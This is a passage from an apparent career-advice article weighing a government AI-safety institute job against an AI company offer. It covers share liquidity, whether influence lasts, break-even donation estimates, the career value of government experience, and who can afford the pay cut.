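Staff at a private company normally can't sell their shares until it arranges a sale, as Anthropic did in February 2026, when it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. An engineer who leaves for government between sales may be barred from the work she was hired to do because she owns shares she can't sell. She should ask the government employer about this before resigning, because she will usually have lost her unvested shares by the time she starts.

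### What if the influence doesn't last?

Candidates can easily overestimate how much influence a job has. Officials may invite a researcher to important meetings and still ignore what she says. She will notice when a decision goes her way, but rarely learn whether it would have gone that way without her. A candidate can get a more realistic picture by asking the last two people in the job to name a decision that changed because of their work, and then checking with someone who was involved in that decision.

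Even real influence can disappear quickly, as the American centre's staff found when the administration stopped them from publishing their assessments. It can also recover, and someone who leaves during a bad period can miss the improvement. *Reflections on AISI* describes a period when there seemed to be fewer useful things a government could do about AI, followed by a recent expansion that made Irving more optimistic about working there.

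Being able to leave reduces this risk. The 50% column in the table assumes that the researcher stays for the whole year even if the job has no influence. Suppose she learns after three months that it has none and can go straight to the company. If the next candidate is 80% as good, the break-even value falls from $2,150,000 to about $1,340,000. So it is worth asking the company whether the offer will still be open later, and deciding in advance what would be a reason to leave, such as nobody outside her team having used her results by a certain date.

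Short appointments also limit the cost. In the main example, two years in the government job would mean giving up about $230,000 in donations, a tenth of the amount for a twenty-year career. But new officials need time to learn who makes decisions and to earn their trust, so they are likely to have the least influence in their first few months. A one-year appointment may be too short for someone who has never worked in government.

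Government experience can lead to better jobs later. CAIF, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, appointed Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive from October 2026, after she spent two years working on strategy at AISI. Leung has become an adviser to the prime minister, and Irving now helps run his own research organisation. These are success stories, though, and employers don't announce when a former official has struggled to find work. Irving and Leung also already had senior experience at AI companies.

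A job's later benefits are also worth less if AI changes very quickly. In a May 2026 interview that Qureshi wrote up for 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd argues that AI research and development could be automated within a few years. If he is right, a candidate should care more about what she can do in the next two years and less about what the job might lead to in ten.

### Who can afford the pay cut?

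The calculation treats money a person needs for rent the same as money she could give away, which many people can't do. Someone who takes home about $130,000 a year from the government job but spends $160,000 a year on a family home and childcare (an invented figure) will need $60,000 in savings to get through two years.

At Anthropic she would take home about $68,000 more, so with the same spending she could save $38,000 a year. After about a year and a half, she could afford two years in government. Irving and Leung both worked at AI companies before going into government.

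She might never leave, because it would be easy to buy a more expensive house or wait for one more set of shares to vest. If she did leave, she would arrive in government with the conflicts of interest that make people distrust former company staff. 80,000 Hours suggests that anyone who joins an AI company should be financially and psychologically ready to quit, and should regularly ask whether they still could. One way to stay financially ready is to live on what the government job would pay from the start and save the rest.

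An academic or a charity worker may earn more at AISI than before, and someone without a company offer gives up nothing by accepting a government job. The pay cut is mainly a barrier for people with highly paid alternatives and little saved, such as engineers in their thirties who support children or parents. Some of them are the senior technical people whom Irving thought government was missing. They can reasonably decide that the pay cut would be too hard on their families, though an employer could make it easier by letting them work from a cheaper city.
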